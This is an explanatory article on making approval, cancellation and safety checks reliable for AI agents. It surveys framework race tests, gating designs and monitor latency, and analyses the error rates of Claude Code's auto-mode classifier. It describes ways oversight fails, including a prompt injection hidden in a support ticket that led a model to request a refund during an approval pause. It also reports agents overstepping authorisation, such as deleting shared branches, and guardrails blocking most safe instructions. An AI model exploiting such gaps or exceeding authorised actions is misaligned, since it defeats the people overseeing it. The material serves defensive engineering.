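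On their Linux machine the reliable method took 135 microseconds. The repeated checks took 30 with the seven extra rounds that Dean and Hu had recommended and 393 with a hundred, but failed in both cases. Tsafrir and colleagues object that the reliable method isn't portable, because Unix systems differ in how a process gives up privileges. Dean and Hu had suggested a simpler change to the kernel, a new option that would make `open()` use the permissions of the person who started the program.

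Kernel developers have closed many such gaps one at a time. *Operating System Transactions* (Porter, Hofmann and colleagues, 2009) reports that Linux and Solaris added more than a dozen system calls in seven years to deal with file system races. One of these, `openat`, looks up a file starting from a directory that the program already holds open, so nobody can redirect the lookup by changing the path above that directory.

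Linux also added an option to 15 calls to fix a race over inherited files. A program used to open a file with one call and mark it as private with another. If a second thread started a new program between the two calls, that program inherited the open file. With the new option, a single call opens the file and marks it as private.

Porter and colleagues argued that fixing races one at a time would never end, and built a version of Linux called TxOS that lets programs group system calls into a transaction. A program calls `sys_xbegin()`, checks the file, opens it, writes to it and calls `sys_xend()`. If another process tries to change something the transaction has used, the kernel either makes that process wait or aborts the transaction. An attacker's change to a link therefore takes effect either before the transaction, so the check catches it, or after the program has finished with the file.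 Installing a software package inside a transaction took about 10% longer. The project's code page, *Operating system demonstrating system transactions*, describes TxOS as a proof of concept that covers 150 system calls.

A TxOS transaction also can't send a message outside itself and wait for the reply. The system may hold the message until the transaction commits, but the transaction can't commit until the reply arrives, so the program would then wait forever. This limit applies to agents, since a program in such a transaction couldn't get a verdict from a remote language model or request a refund from the payment processor.

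Database transactions may allow such calls, but the database then has to keep records locked while it waits or risk having to restart the transaction. The shop could instead have the language model assess the refund outside the transaction and return a verdict with the versions of the records it relied on. The transaction then only compares those versions with the current ones and, if they match, makes the changes, which usually takes a few milliseconds. The shop calls the payment processor afterwards.

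### Execution grants for agents

EBL-Core, proposed by Wu and colleagues in September 2026, combines several of these techniques. It sets out the rules that a system must follow before an agent's action receives permission to run. This permission, called an execution grant, covers one fully specified action. A grant starts as "issued" and can become "consumed", "expired" or "revoked", but can never return to "issued".

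In the worked example, a company wants to transfer up to 10,000 units of a digital currency to a supplier called Alice. The agent prepares a transfer of 7,500. The system checks it against the original instruction, two levels of policy, a list of approved recipients, the account balance and the required approvals. It then issues a grant that contains digests of the transfer and of the evidence. If someone changes the recipient to Bob, the digest no longer matches and the grant fails. It also fails if an approval expires or a policy gets a new version.

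When the agent's software tries to use the grant, the system must check the current conditions, mark the grant as used and carry out the action in one indivisible step. It can do this with a transaction or a write conditional on a version number. Repeating the check before a separate action isn't enough if anything could change between them.

Wu and colleagues tested a small implementation. In each of 100 trials, they sent 32 simultaneous requests to use the same grant, and exactly one succeeded. In another 100 trials, they sent a request to use a grant at the same time as a request to revoke it, and no action took place after a revocation. However, one program held all the grants in memory, and a single lock protected both the grant and a simulated action. The tests show that the rules are consistent enough to implement, but no lock that the shop holds can cover a real payment processor.

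The rules may also be too strict for a busy account. The conditions at the time of use must exactly match the recorded ones, which in the example include a version number for the account's ledger. If every transaction raises that number, an unrelated deposit would cancel the grant, even though the account would then have more money to cover the transfer.

The proposal leaves the hardest parts to whoever deploys it. They must make sure that no other path leads to the same effect, that the software carries out the action as approved, and that the evidence is true. They must also provide the atomic commit. For the shop's refund, this requires either a payment processor that accepts the grant as a condition or a record in the shop's own database that every form of compensation must respect.

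### What a condition cannot cover

Some services don't accept conditions on a request. Mail servers, for instance, generally can't send a message only if an order is in a certain state. The shop can put its own service in front of such a system, give that service the only credential, and make the decision in the shop's database before anything is sent. This protects against changes that go through the database, but not against a colleague who writes to the customer from a personal account. In some cases, the shop can also delay the message until a slower check has finished.

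A condition also can't account for a fact that nobody has recorded. If the colleague promises a replacement on the phone at 10:00:01 but enters it at 10:00:20, the order is still at version 17 when the refund commits. The replacement booking will then fail, which prevents a double payment, but the colleague has to call the customer back. The shop could shorten the recording delay by having staff open a claim on the order at the start of a call, so that the refund service finds it.

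Judgements about intent are harder still. Suppose a language model approves the refund because the customer's message seems honest and asks for money back. The shop can give the conversation a version number too, and refuse the refund if the customer has since written "I'd rather have a replacement". But the shop can only use the number to detect that the conversation has changed. If the customer was lying about the broken machine, or the model misread the message, every version and digest will match and the refund will go through. Wu and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their transfer example. Their system can detect that someone has replaced Alice with Bob after the approval, but not that Alice was the wrong recipient from the start.

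## Making pause, reject and cancel stop every action

A conditional write can stop a single refund that relies on outdated facts. But an agent often has several actions in progress at once, and a person who presses "reject" or "cancel" expects all of them to stop. In many agent frameworks (the ready-made software developers use to run agents), some of those actions continue.

In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan tested six frameworks against a four-part contract. A run is one execution of the agent on a task, and a gated action is one that needs a person's decision before the agent can take it.

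1. While a run waits for approval, none of its gated actions takes effect.
2. A rejected action never takes effect.
3. When a run resumes, each action takes effect at most once.
4. After the software reports a cancellation or timeout, nothing more from that run takes effect.

An action takes effect at its commit point, so a tool may keep calculating during a pause as long as it doesn't send the refund. No framework formally guarantees this contract, but the documentation encourages people to expect it. LangChain's *Interrupts*, a guide to the framework LangGraph, describes a feature that lets developers "pause graph execution at specific points and wait for external input". A reader could easily take this to mean the whole run pauses.

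Khan built a small workflow for each test, with ordinary functions in place of a model, so any failure came from the framework. Each function wrote to a log at its commit point, and Khan decided in advance what would count as a violation.

### An action beside the approval

Suppose the shop's agent responds to an angry customer by requesting a $400 refund and a $50 voucher in the same turn. Both are supposed to wait for a manager's approval.

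- **10:00:00.** The framework starts two parallel branches. The refund's branch reaches the approval step and pauses.
- **10:00:01.** The voucher's branch keeps running and issues the voucher.
- **10:02:00.** The manager rejects the request, but the customer already has the voucher.

In all five frameworks that can ask for approval before an action, the request for approval suspended only its own branch, and the sibling branch kept running. The sixth framework, CrewAI, asked for feedback only after the tool had run. A faster manager wouldn't help, because the sibling finishes before the framework returns control to the software that could deliver a decision. When Khan repeated the test with a real web request, the web request arrived 512 milliseconds before the scripted rejection.

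Khan then generated 1,000 random LangGraph workflows, each with one approval and up to three effects. LangGraph works in steps, and branches that are ready at the same time share a step. All 577 effects that shared a step with the approval ran during the pause. None of the 331 parallel effects due in later steps ran, nor did any of the 363 that came after the approval on its own path. A LangGraph developer can protect an action by putting an approval directly before it, but the approval won't stop actions on other branches that share its step.

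### An action that runs twice

Now suppose that one step of the workflow issues the voucher and then asks the manager to approve the refund.

- **10:00:00.** The step issues the voucher and pauses for approval.
- **10:05:00.** The manager approves the refund.
- **10:05:01.** The framework restarts the step from the beginning and issues a second voucher before it pays the refund.

LangGraph and its JavaScript version both reran code from before the pause, which LangChain's *add human in the loop* warns will happen. Three other frameworks recorded completed work and didn't repeat it. In the random workflows, LangGraph reran the approval step every time but never repeated an effect that had finished in another step, so moving the voucher into its own step avoids the duplicate.

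A task can still run again after a crash. Khan reported that LangGraph didn't guarantee whether it saved a task's results or the next checkpoint first. After a crash between the two saves, some machines repeated the task and others didn't.

### An action that outlives the stop

Cancellation fails when the work is already under way somewhere the framework can't interrupt it:

- **10:00:00.** A worker thread, which runs alongside the main program, starts preparing the refund.
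- **10:00:02.** The manager presses cancel, and the framework reports that the run has stopped.
- **10:00:05.** The thread sends the refund.

All five Python frameworks allowed this. Python can interrupt an asynchronous function while it is waiting for something, but it has no general way to stop a thread from outside. When Khan wrote the same tool as an asynchronous function, it stopped cleanly in the three frameworks tested. In the JavaScript version of LangGraph, even asynchronous tools ran to the end. *Agentao* (2026), another system for running agents, passes a cancellation signal to tools that support one, but a tool that ignores the signal can still finish.

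A deadline can fail in the same way, and the agent may then make things worse:

- **10:00:00.** A tool starts a refund with a ten-second limit.
- **10:00:10.** The framework reports a timeout.
- **10:00:12.** The refund commits.
- **10:00:15.** The agent, which has received only the timeout, requests the refund again.

The frameworks differed most on deadlines:

| Framework | Sibling runs during approval | Action repeats on resume | Worker finishes after cancellation | Action lands after reported timeout |
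|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| CrewAI | No prior approval | Not tested | Yes | No, but the report comes late |
| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes, even without a thread | Yes |

CrewAI kept the caller waiting past the deadline until the action had taken effect, then reported a timeout. OpenAI's software did not allow its timeout to be attached to a synchronous tool, which is probably better because a developer learns about the problem while writing the tool. LangGraph and Microsoft's framework had no built-in timeout for a run, so Khan tested them with a deadline set in ordinary Python code.

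Telling the agent to check before it retries helps only if the check can find the first write. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, ran 25,930 trials in which an agent's write timed out or returned an error. Frontier models told to act exactly once duplicated the write in 0.5% of trials when it had gone through and only the confirmation was lost, but in 56% when the first request was still in progress. Li also proved that checking alone can't prevent duplicates unless there is a limit on how long a request can stay in progress. A better remedy is an idempotency key, a label that lets the receiving service recognise a repeated request. Offering one on every write cut the duplicate rate from 28% to 4%.

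### How often agents trigger the sibling failure

The sibling failure can occur only when a model requests several actions at once. Khan gave five models ten tasks, 100 times each, and counted how often they requested a consequential action and a harmless lookup in the same turn. GPT-4o did so in 14% of runs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 4%. The rate depended heavily on the task, and GPT-4o reached 75% on one cleanup job. The service that relayed the requests made the first results for the other three models unreliable. In repeat tests through other services, Llama 3.3 70B requested both together in 8% of usable runs, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 2% and DeepSeek V4 Flash in none.

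Khan then connected four models to LangGraph and ran three of the tasks that had produced the combination. In 215 of 1,200 runs, the consequential action took effect while the approval was pending:

| Model | Runs in which the action took effect during the pause |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 133 of 300 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56 of 300 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26 of 300 |
| DeepSeek | 0 of 300 |

The action took effect every time a model produced the combination, as expected, because the test workflow put the approval and the consequential action on separate branches. Putting the approval directly before the action would have given a different result. The figures therefore mainly measure how often these models request actions together on tasks chosen to encourage it.

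On more natural tasks, the models mostly made their changes one at a time. Khan recorded 431 turns with tool calls from GPT-4o and Claude on τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark that other researchers wrote. None of the 71 turns that included a write also included a lookup. GPT-4o combined two or more writes in nine of its 52 turns with writes, and Claude never did.

This habit is unreliable. When Khan gave GPT-4o five jobs that each needed two independent actions, such as deploying software and notifying a team, it requested both actions in one turn in all 500 runs. Such jobs aren't unusual, since the reference solutions for 45 of τ-bench's 115 retail tasks need at least two writes. An attacker can also get a model to combine requests in one turn. When Khan hid an instruction to issue a refund in a support ticket, GPT-4o requested the refund alongside lookups in 95 of 100 runs, and the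 refund went through during the pause in all 95.

Khan found 13 public bug reports that directly described one of these failures, including five about parallel approvals. None of the five described an action taking effect while someone was still deciding. That may be because nobody noticed, but the evidence for this failure is much better from tests than from real use.

### One gate outside the framework

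An obvious alternative is a workflow engine built to survive crashes. Khan ran the same tests on Temporal, a widely used one, and it solved only the problem of repeated actions. It avoids them by recording the result of each completed activity and reusing it when a workflow resumes. A sibling activity still ran while another branch waited for approval, though nothing in Temporal's documentation suggests that it would wait. A cancelled activity ran to the end unless it regularly reported its progress to the server, which is how activities learn of a cancellation. Activities could also finish after their deadline.

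Khan's repair, SoundGate, is a small separate program that every action must ask for permission. A wrapper of about 20 lines around each tool sends the gate the run's identifier and a key that names the action, and performs the action only if the gate answers "release". The gate applies four rules in this order:

1. If someone has cancelled the run, refuse.
2. If the gate has already released this action in this run, refuse it as a duplicate.
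3. If someone has rejected the action, refuse.
4. If the action needs approval, hold it until a person decides.

The gate releases anything else. In the shop, the refund and the voucher would both wait at the gate, whichever branch they came from. If the manager rejects them, neither happens. The gate would also block a restarted step that tried again to issue the voucher, or a worker thread that tried to act after a cancellation. The framework's branches still race each other, but their actions take effect only if the gate releases them.

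With SoundGate in place, none of the 1,200 live runs had an effect during the pause. SoundGate also blocked every failure that Khan had found in the six frameworks. To measure the delay it adds, Khan ran 20 τ-bench retail tasks with every write approved immediately. The gate released all 20 writes and added a median of 1.1 milliseconds per write, which is negligible in a conversation of 30 to 40 seconds. If the gate saves each decision to disk before responding, so that the decisions survive a crash, the median delay rises to between 7 and 11 milliseconds.

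Khan also verified the gate's logic mathematically. One tool explored all 74.8 million states that a model of the gate can reach with four runs and three keys, and another checked a proof for any number of runs and keys. Neither found a violation in the final version. Because both results apply to a model, Khan compared it with the real code over 12 million random operations and found no difference. Before it was finished, the work also exposed a bug that could release the same action twice. The proof does not cover the compiler, standard library or operating system.

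### What the gate leaves to the builder

SoundGate depends on complete mediation, so a single unwrapped tool can bypass it. When Khan blocked the tools' network access to everything except the gate, an unwrapped tool failed visibly. A real refund tool would also be unable to reach the payment processor under that restriction, so the service that holds the payment credential would have to send the request.

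The gate also has no general pause. It holds only the actions that a developer has marked as needing approval, so an unmarked email can still go out while the manager is deciding. A pause button that stops every action requires an additional rule.

The gate can't detect a repeat if each attempt gets a new key, and it refuses the second of two different actions if they share a key. `refund:5012` is a good key if the shop refunds each order only once, but it would block the second of two legitimate partial refunds.

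A harder problem is that the gate's permission and the action are still separate steps. Suppose the gate releases the refund at 10:00:02, the manager cancels at 10:00:03, and the payment processor accepts the refund at 10:00:05. The fourth part of the contract has failed, even though every rule worked. Khan acknowledges that the gate can't recall an action already on its way to an outside service. The cancel screen should therefore list any released actions whose outcome is unknown, and shouldn't report that everything has stopped until those actions finish.

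A crash between the release and the refund causes the opposite error. The gate will refuse the retry as a duplicate and the customer will never get the money, which an "at most once" guarantee allows. The shop can recover by checking with the payment processor whether it received the refund, or by retrying with the same idempotency key if the processor accepts one.

### Approved actions have to happen

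Software that never did anything would satisfy all four parts of the contract, so Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, tested whether approved actions happen as well as whether rejected ones don't. Some frameworks failed to carry out approved actions. After certain parallel pauses, a later version of CrewAI recorded the approval but never returned to the approved step, and half of 672 approved actions didn't happen. In Google's Agent Development Kit, a person could approve two cancellations in one reply and have only one carried out. Both were carried out when the person approved them in separate replies.

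Deng and colleagues also tested 59 public workflows from the automation platform n8n and found four that still carried out the action after a person chose "Reject". Three never checked the response. The fourth followed its rejection branch, but that branch set the status to "Approved". All four passed a check that only searched the workflow's source for an approval step, so a builder has to press "Reject" and see whether the action still runs.

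Withdrawing an approval in conversation may not work either. In four tests with the framework Agno, a person approved a bank transfer, then wrote a message withdrawing that approval and approving a different transfer. The framework made the original transfer before it processed the message. To revoke an approval reliably, the software has to change the pending approval directly.

### Settling the whole batch first

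A framework can also prevent the sibling failure by collecting every decision before it starts any action. The system described in *Metis* (Yu, 2026) does this when a model requests several calls in one turn. The shop's voucher would wait until the manager had decided on the refund. This rule is simpler, but it would also delay a harmless order lookup in the same batch.

Metis then decides which of the permitted calls can overlap. It puts each call in one of four classes:

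| Class | How Metis runs the call |
|---|---|
| Safe | In parallel with other calls |
| Queue | In order, one at a time, but alongside Safe calls |
| Exclusive | Alone, after earlier calls have finished |
| Background | Separately, with an immediate acknowledgement |

The class can depend on the arguments as well as the tool, so reading a file and overwriting it can be in different classes. In 30 paired runs of five small calls, the median time was 14.1 milliseconds with this scheduling and 26.0 milliseconds when every call had to run alone. The workload deliberately included calls that could overlap, so the gain on other workloads may be smaller.

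The classes are only as reliable as the tools' own descriptions. If a tool is labelled Safe but writes to a file, it can race with another call. An acknowledgement from a Background call doesn't mean the work is done, so the software has to track such calls separately for "cancel" to stop them. Metis also can't undo partial work. In one of Yu's tests, a tool wrote some data and then failed, and the data stayed.

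### Several agents on the same records

Settling one agent's batch doesn't control what another agent does with the same records. *Position* (2026) argues that many failures in multi-agent systems are really concurrency problems, and that long model response times make them worse.

*CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang et al., 2026) records an example on a live computing cluster. One agent had to repair services running a faulty software version, and another had to create a test copy of one of those services.

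1. The repair agent listed the faulty services.
2. The other agent read the faulty version and made its copy from it.
3. The repair agent fixed every service on its list, which did not include the new copy.

Both agents reported success, but the copy was faulty. If the agents had worked one after the other, in either order, the copy would have had the right version. Giving each agent its own objects to change would not have helped, because they were already changing different ones.

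In ten workloads designed to produce such conflicts, agents without any coordination got the right result in only 13% of trials. Locks corrected most of the errors, but the agents were then barely faster than if they had worked one at a time, because they often waited for each other's locks. Restarting an agent whenever its facts had changed was slower than working one at a time and used 83% more tokens, the units of text that models process. The shop's conditional writes avoid most of this extra work, because a conflict means repeating one check rather than the agent's whole task.

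CoAgent ranks the agents at the start. When an agent changes something that a later-ranked agent has read, CoAgent notifies the later agent, which decides whether its work needs repair. This was 1.4 times as fast as running the agents one at a time, but in five of 100 trials an agent wrongly judged that a change didn't matter. Such an error may be acceptable in a configuration that someone can correct later. For actions that nobody can undo, such as payments, CoAgent instead makes the agent wait until all earlier-ranked agents have finished.

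Software can also track which records each agent reads and refuse an agent's write if any record it read has since changed. *S-Bus* (2026), also by Khan, does this by observing the agents' network traffic. According to Lyu and colleagues, however, S-Bus couldn't observe 74% of the reads in one of its coding tests, so it couldn't check those reads.

Even a perfect version check may not give the result the shop wants. The blog post *TOCTOU Race Conditions in Multi-Agent Systems* describes a refund agent and a fraud agent working on the same stolen account:

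- **0 milliseconds.** The refund agent reads the account and finds no freeze.
- **80 milliseconds.** The fraud agent flags the account and starts to freeze it.
- **150 milliseconds.** The refund agent pays out $4,800.
- **200 milliseconds.** The freeze takes effect.

The post recommends transactions, version checks or similar techniques. But a refund conditional on "the account is not frozen" would still succeed at 150 milliseconds, because the freeze hadn't taken effect yet. Paying the refund and then freezing the account is a valid order for the database. To stop the payment, the fraud agent has to lock the account or mark it "under review" as soon as it becomes suspicious, and the system has to block refunds while the lock or mark is in place.

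### Tests to run before relying on the stop button

A builder can test for most of these failures with a test account and a script that replaces the model and sends the same calls every time. As in the earlier tests, the builder should use the payment processor's records to decide whether a test passes.

1. Request two gated actions in one turn and leave the approval pending. Neither should happen.
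2. Approve one and reject the other. The approved action should happen once and the rejected one never, even if the script requests it again.
3. Approve both in a single reply. Both should happen once.
4. Put an action before an approval in the same step, then approve. Repeat the test, but kill and restart the software during the pause. The earlier action should happen only once each time.
5. Cancel while a tool is working, first before it asks for permission and then just after it receives it. Wait longer than the tool could possibly take, and check that the cancel screen reported the outcome correctly.
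6. Let a deadline pass while a refund is in progress, then have the script retry it. The customer should get one refund.
7. Have two agents act on the same order at the same moment, and swap which one starts first.

The builder should repeat the tests after upgrades and routine changes to settings. In *When Routine Operations Break Architectural Pattern Relationships in LLM Agent Harnesses*, Xia, Lu and colleagues (2026) used the documented setting to switch a policy plugin from observing to enforcing. This placed it after the plugin that asks for human approval. When a person then approved a forbidden edit, the software carried it out without checking it against the policy, although both plugins were still active.

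## Fitting the depth of the check to the time available

Software can apply a spending limit or a version check in milliseconds. Deciding whether a customer's story justifies a refund takes more reasoning, and if the check is synchronous, the refund can't go through until it finishes. The delay keeps the customer waiting and leaves more time for the order to change. The builder has to decide how much delay is acceptable and which checks fit within it.

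### Setting the budget

A time budget is easier to set for a whole task than for a single check. In *Safety Sentry*, Chen, Hu and Wang (2026) timed an agent running on GPT-5.5 at 3.75 seconds per step with no checks. At that speed, a refund conversation with ten tool calls takes about 38 seconds. Suppose the shop will accept 4 more seconds. If every call gets the same check, each check can take 0.4 seconds. But eight of the calls may be order lookups, which a fixed rule can let through almost instantly. That leaves about 2 seconds each to check the refund and the email to the customer.

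More generally, if a share *q* of all actions goes to a check that takes time *t* on average, the check adds an average of *qt* per action. Halving *q* saves as much time as halving *t* and is often easier, because it only takes a rule that exempts more of the harmless actions. But each new exemption needs the kind of audit described earlier.

How long a task takes depends on the average time per check, but the time limit on a check has to allow for slow cases. The builder should therefore also measure the time within which 99% of checks finish, while running as many agents at once as the shop expects on a busy day.

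### What each kind of check can decide

Published times are hard to compare because researchers measure them differently. Chen and colleagues timed each check separately, as did Palumbo and colleagues for FORGE, their system for enforcing formal policies. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, added up the times of all the checks in an episode, one attempt by a simulated household robot to carry out an instruction. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VIGIL*, timed one pass over the record of a whole run. Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, reported an average time per task.

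| Kind of check | Measured time | What the time covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules (AgentSpec) | 0.00 s | One episode | Wang and colleagues |
| Logic rules (FORGE) | Median 0.19 ms in the monitor, 0.72 ms measured from the agent's side | One check | Palumbo and colleagues |
| Constraint solver (VIGIL) | 0.27 s, plus 4.05 s to translate the policy | One recorded run | Li and colleagues |
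| Bounds on probability | 0.22 s, 0.30 s and 1.93 s on three sets of tasks | One task | Solko-Breslin and colleagues |
| Small classifier (Llama Guard 3 8B) | 0.15 s | One check | Chen and colleagues |
| Small classifiers (Llama Guard 3 Vision, EMBGuard) | 0.12 to 0.60 s | One episode | Wang and colleagues |
| Small model that explains its verdict (Safety Sentry) | 1.57 s | One check | Chen and colleagues |
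| Systems that consult a language model repeatedly (RoboGuard, MADRA, RoboSafe) | 7.59 s, 9.72 s and 22.81 s | One episode | Wang and colleagues |

The hardware and tasks differ as well, so only the large differences between rows mean much.

A fixed rule compares an action with a pattern, such as a refund above $500 or a command that deletes files. Checking takes longer as rules are added, but the time should stay negligible for any list a person could maintain. However, a rule catches only what its author foresaw. Wang and colleagues attacked a robot's planning model with disguised instructions to do harm, such as starting a fire. The harm occurred in 48% of attempts with no guardrail and in 36% with AgentSpec's rules.

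FORGE's policies are written in Datalog, a logic language in which rules can build on one another. The shop could use it to stop the agent from leaking customer records:

1. A tool result that contains a customer's record is sensitive.
2. Anything that depends on something sensitive is also sensitive.
3. Refuse to send anything sensitive to an outside address.

The second rule refers to itself, so it follows the data through any number of steps. Datalog always reaches an answer on a finite set of facts. For a given policy, the evaluation time grows at most polynomially with the number of facts, and therefore with the length of the run. The monitor also has to wait until its record of events includes everything that led to the action.

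These checks can apply any policy that can be stated exactly in terms of recorded facts, which includes much of a refund policy. Palumbo and colleagues translated the customer-service rules of a simulated airline and a simulated retailer into Datalog and enforced them on three models. The share of tasks that the agents completed correctly rose from 74.7% to 81.5% for the airline and from 86.3% to 87.4% for the retailer, and average running times changed by less than 7%.

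A check that takes under a millisecond can still slow an agent down, because the agent has to respond to each refusal. In one test, agents needed a supervisor's approval before they could query a drug database. They usually tried without it, were refused, obtained approval and tried again, which raised the average run time from 59.4 to 67.3 seconds. A strict policy can also block legitimate work. On the AgentDojo test suite, one FORGE policy cut the attack success rate from 14.1% to 0.9%, but the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 83.7% to 62.5%.

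Recording each decision may take longer than applying the rules. He and Yu cite a median of 53 milliseconds for Open Agent Passport, which applies fixed policies and signs an audit record for each decision.

VIGIL checks rules about the order of events and about whether two steps concern the same thing. For the shop, one such rule would be "before any refund, the agent must have looked up that same order". VIGIL turns the rule and the record of the run into logical formulas and passes them to an SMT solver, a program that works out whether a set of conditions can all be true together. If the record contradicts the rule, the solver identifies the step that broke it. VIGIL can't check rules that require something to happen later, such as a confirmation email after every refund, until the run ends.

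FORGE could enforce many of the same rules. VIGIL's main convenience is that a language model drafts them from written instructions, which takes 4.05 of the average 4.38 seconds. This time hardly grew with longer runs, and a builder can avoid most of it by storing the translated rules. The solver takes only 0.27 seconds, but running it before each action could add about 5 seconds over 20 actions.

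On 152 recorded runs, VIGIL flagged 69 of the 72 that broke a rule and 8 of the 80 that did not. Claude Opus 4.6, given the same records and policies, flagged 48 of the runs that broke a rule and 5 of those that did not. For rules about order, a solver can therefore catch more violations than a strong language model. The translation of the rules still needs review, since one false alarm arose because the model had dropped the word "bulk" when translating a rule about bulk changes to a calendar.

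Logic rules and solvers both need facts that are either true or false, but often the monitor has only a classifier's estimate. Suppose a classifier estimates a 45% chance that one message contains confidential figures and a 25% chance that another does. The agent wants to send a summary of both to an outside service. A monitor that ignores anything below 50% will treat both messages as harmless, even though the chance that at least one is confidential could be as high as 70%.

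Solko-Breslin and colleagues calculate this kind of upper limit for a whole chain of actions without assuming that errors are independent. Assuming independence can lead to a dangerous underestimate of the risk. For example, a redaction tool that misses sensitive text 10% of the time will probably miss the same text if it is run again on the same file, so the second run probably won't reduce the risk to the 1% that independence would imply.

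An exact calculation doubles in size with each added fact. The researchers' approximation grows roughly with the square of the number of facts, and it can overstate the risk but never understate it. The two faster averages come from small problems, because the researchers left out tasks with more than 12 input facts and rules. Over a long run, the upper limit on risk can climb to 100% even if each risk is small, and the monitor would then block everything.

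The builder needs a trained model for questions that nobody has reduced to facts and rules, such as whether an email is appropriate. How long the check takes depends largely on how much text the model generates. Llama Guard 3 8B produced three tokens on average, enough for "safe" or "unsafe". Safety Sentry, a smaller model on the same type of graphics card, produced 78. Its verdict is to execute the action, ask the user or refuse, followed by a reason and, where needed, a question for the user. The check took 1.57 seconds, which made each 3.75-second agent step about 42% longer. The verdict is available before the explanation is finished, so a builder could release an approved action a little sooner.

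The builder can make Safety Sentry more cautious without making it slower. The model gives a probability to each of its three choices. If refusal is the most likely, the action stops. Otherwise, let *p*<sub>E</sub> be the probability of "execute" and *p*<sub>A</sub> the probability of "ask". The action goes ahead only if

*p*<sub>E</sub> / (*p*<sub>E</sub> + *p*<sub>A</sub>) ≥ τ,

where the builder sets the threshold τ. The best balance was at 0.78 for a password manager and 0.38 for a ticketing system. Safety Sentry chose correctly in 91% of test cases, compared with 73% for the best general-purpose model, Claude Opus 4.7. Part of that lead comes from training on cases labelled in the same way as the test. On an email service that was absent from the training data, the scores were 85% and 81%.

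The slowest systems in the table call a language model several times, and their running time grows with the number of calls. RoboGuard uses a language model to adapt its safety rules to each scene, MADRA has several agents debate the instruction, and RoboSafe reasons about every small movement before the robot makes it. RoboSafe reduced harm under attack to 6%, the lowest in the study, but it also blocked 91% of safe instructions. A builder who chooses a slower check should therefore measure how many safe instructions it blocks as well as how much harm it prevents.

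### Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, combines fixed rules with a language-model reviewer that replaces most requests for human approval. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three tiers:

1. Tools that cannot change anything, such as file reads and searches, run without review. So do commands that the user has approved in advance, unless the approval is broad enough to allow arbitrary code, such as one for every Python command.
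2. Edits to files inside the project also run without review, since the user can inspect and undo them through version control.
3. A classifier running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 reviews everything else, including shell commands, web requests, changes outside the project and the launch of child agents.

The agent could write a harmful script through an edit that skips review under the second tier, and then run it. The classifier receives the agent's earlier tool calls and is instructed to judge what the script does. In principle this covers the shop's `settle.py`, although a language model that checked tool calls missed nearly all the hidden operations in ActPlane's tests.

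The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or tool results. This prevents the agent from arguing for its action and keeps instructions planted in a web page from reaching the classifier directly. Anthropic also found that the classifier did worse on overeager actions when it received the explanations and tool results.

The shop could not copy this design unchanged, because its refund policy depends on whether anyone has already compensated the customer, and that fact appears only in a tool result. Ordinary software would have to look it up and either pass it to the classifier or leave the check to the conditional write. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the company has since started giving its classifier some facts of this kind, including whether code is about to go to a public or private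 destination and whether a project has unsaved work that a command might discard.

Each review has up to two stages. In the first, the model generates a single token, to block or allow, under instructions to err on the side of blocking. If it blocks, the model considers the same material again and reasons before it decides. The input is almost identical, so the second stage can reuse most of the processing. Anthropic measured the errors with and without the second stage:

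| | Harmless calls blocked, of 10,000 real calls | Overeager actions missed, of 52 real cases | Data thefts missed, of 1,000 synthetic cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

An overeager action goes further than the user authorised. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" and the agent tried to delete branches on the shared server. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to.

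The 17% is about nine of 52 actions, which is compatible with a true rate from about 9% to 30%. The cases also come from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so overeager actions that nobody noticed are missing. Those may be harder for a classifier to catch too.

### What the second stage saves and what it costs

Suppose the first stage takes time *t*<sub>1</sub> and the second takes *t*<sub>2</sub>. Every reviewed action waits for the first stage, and a share *p* waits for the second as well. The average delay is therefore

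*t*<sub>1</sub> + *p* *t*<sub>2</sub>.

Anthropic's article gives no times, so this example assumes 0.3 seconds for the first stage and 4 seconds for the second. With *p* at 8.5%, the average check takes 0.3 + 0.085 × 4 = 0.64 seconds. Reasoning about every action would take 4 seconds per action, about six times as long. If only one action in ten reaches the classifier, the average over all actions falls to 0.064 seconds.

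The 0.64 seconds is an average. Most actions take 0.3 seconds, and those that the first stage flags take 4.3. In a run with 20 reviewed actions, there is an 83% chance that at least one takes 4.3 seconds.

The same structure explains why false alarms fell while misses rose. The second stage receives only actions that the first stage has blocked, so it can only release them or leave them blocked. Among 10,000 harmless calls, the first stage blocks 850. The second stage releases about 810 of them and leaves 40 blocked.

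Among dangerous actions, every release is a new miss. Let *m*<sub>1</sub> be the first stage's miss rate and *r* the share of correctly blocked actions that the second stage releases. The combined miss rate is

*m* = *m*<sub>1</sub> + (1 − *m*<sub>1</sub>)*r*.

For the overeager actions, *m*<sub>1</sub> is 6.6% and *m* is 17%, so *r* is about 11%. The second stage released roughly one in nine of the dangerous actions that the first stage had stopped.

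Since *r* can't be negative, *m* can't fall below *m*<sub>1</sub>. A better model in the second stage would bring the combined miss rate closer to 6.6% but never under it. To get below 6.6%, the builder has to make the first stage stricter or send the second stage some of the actions that the first allowed.

The builder can also stop the second stage from releasing the most serious actions. The shop could have a person review every large refund that the first stage flags. At a flag rate of 8.5%, that would be 85 of every 1,000 large refunds, which a small team might manage. Anthropic now has a stricter category for sending code or secrets to an outside destination. The classifier is meant never to approve these actions, and a user who wants to take one has to leave auto mode or run the command by hand.

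The remaining false alarms are tolerable because a blocked agent can carry on and usually finds another way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If a single block ended the run, even a 0.4% false positive rate would stop 55% of harmless runs with 200 actions.

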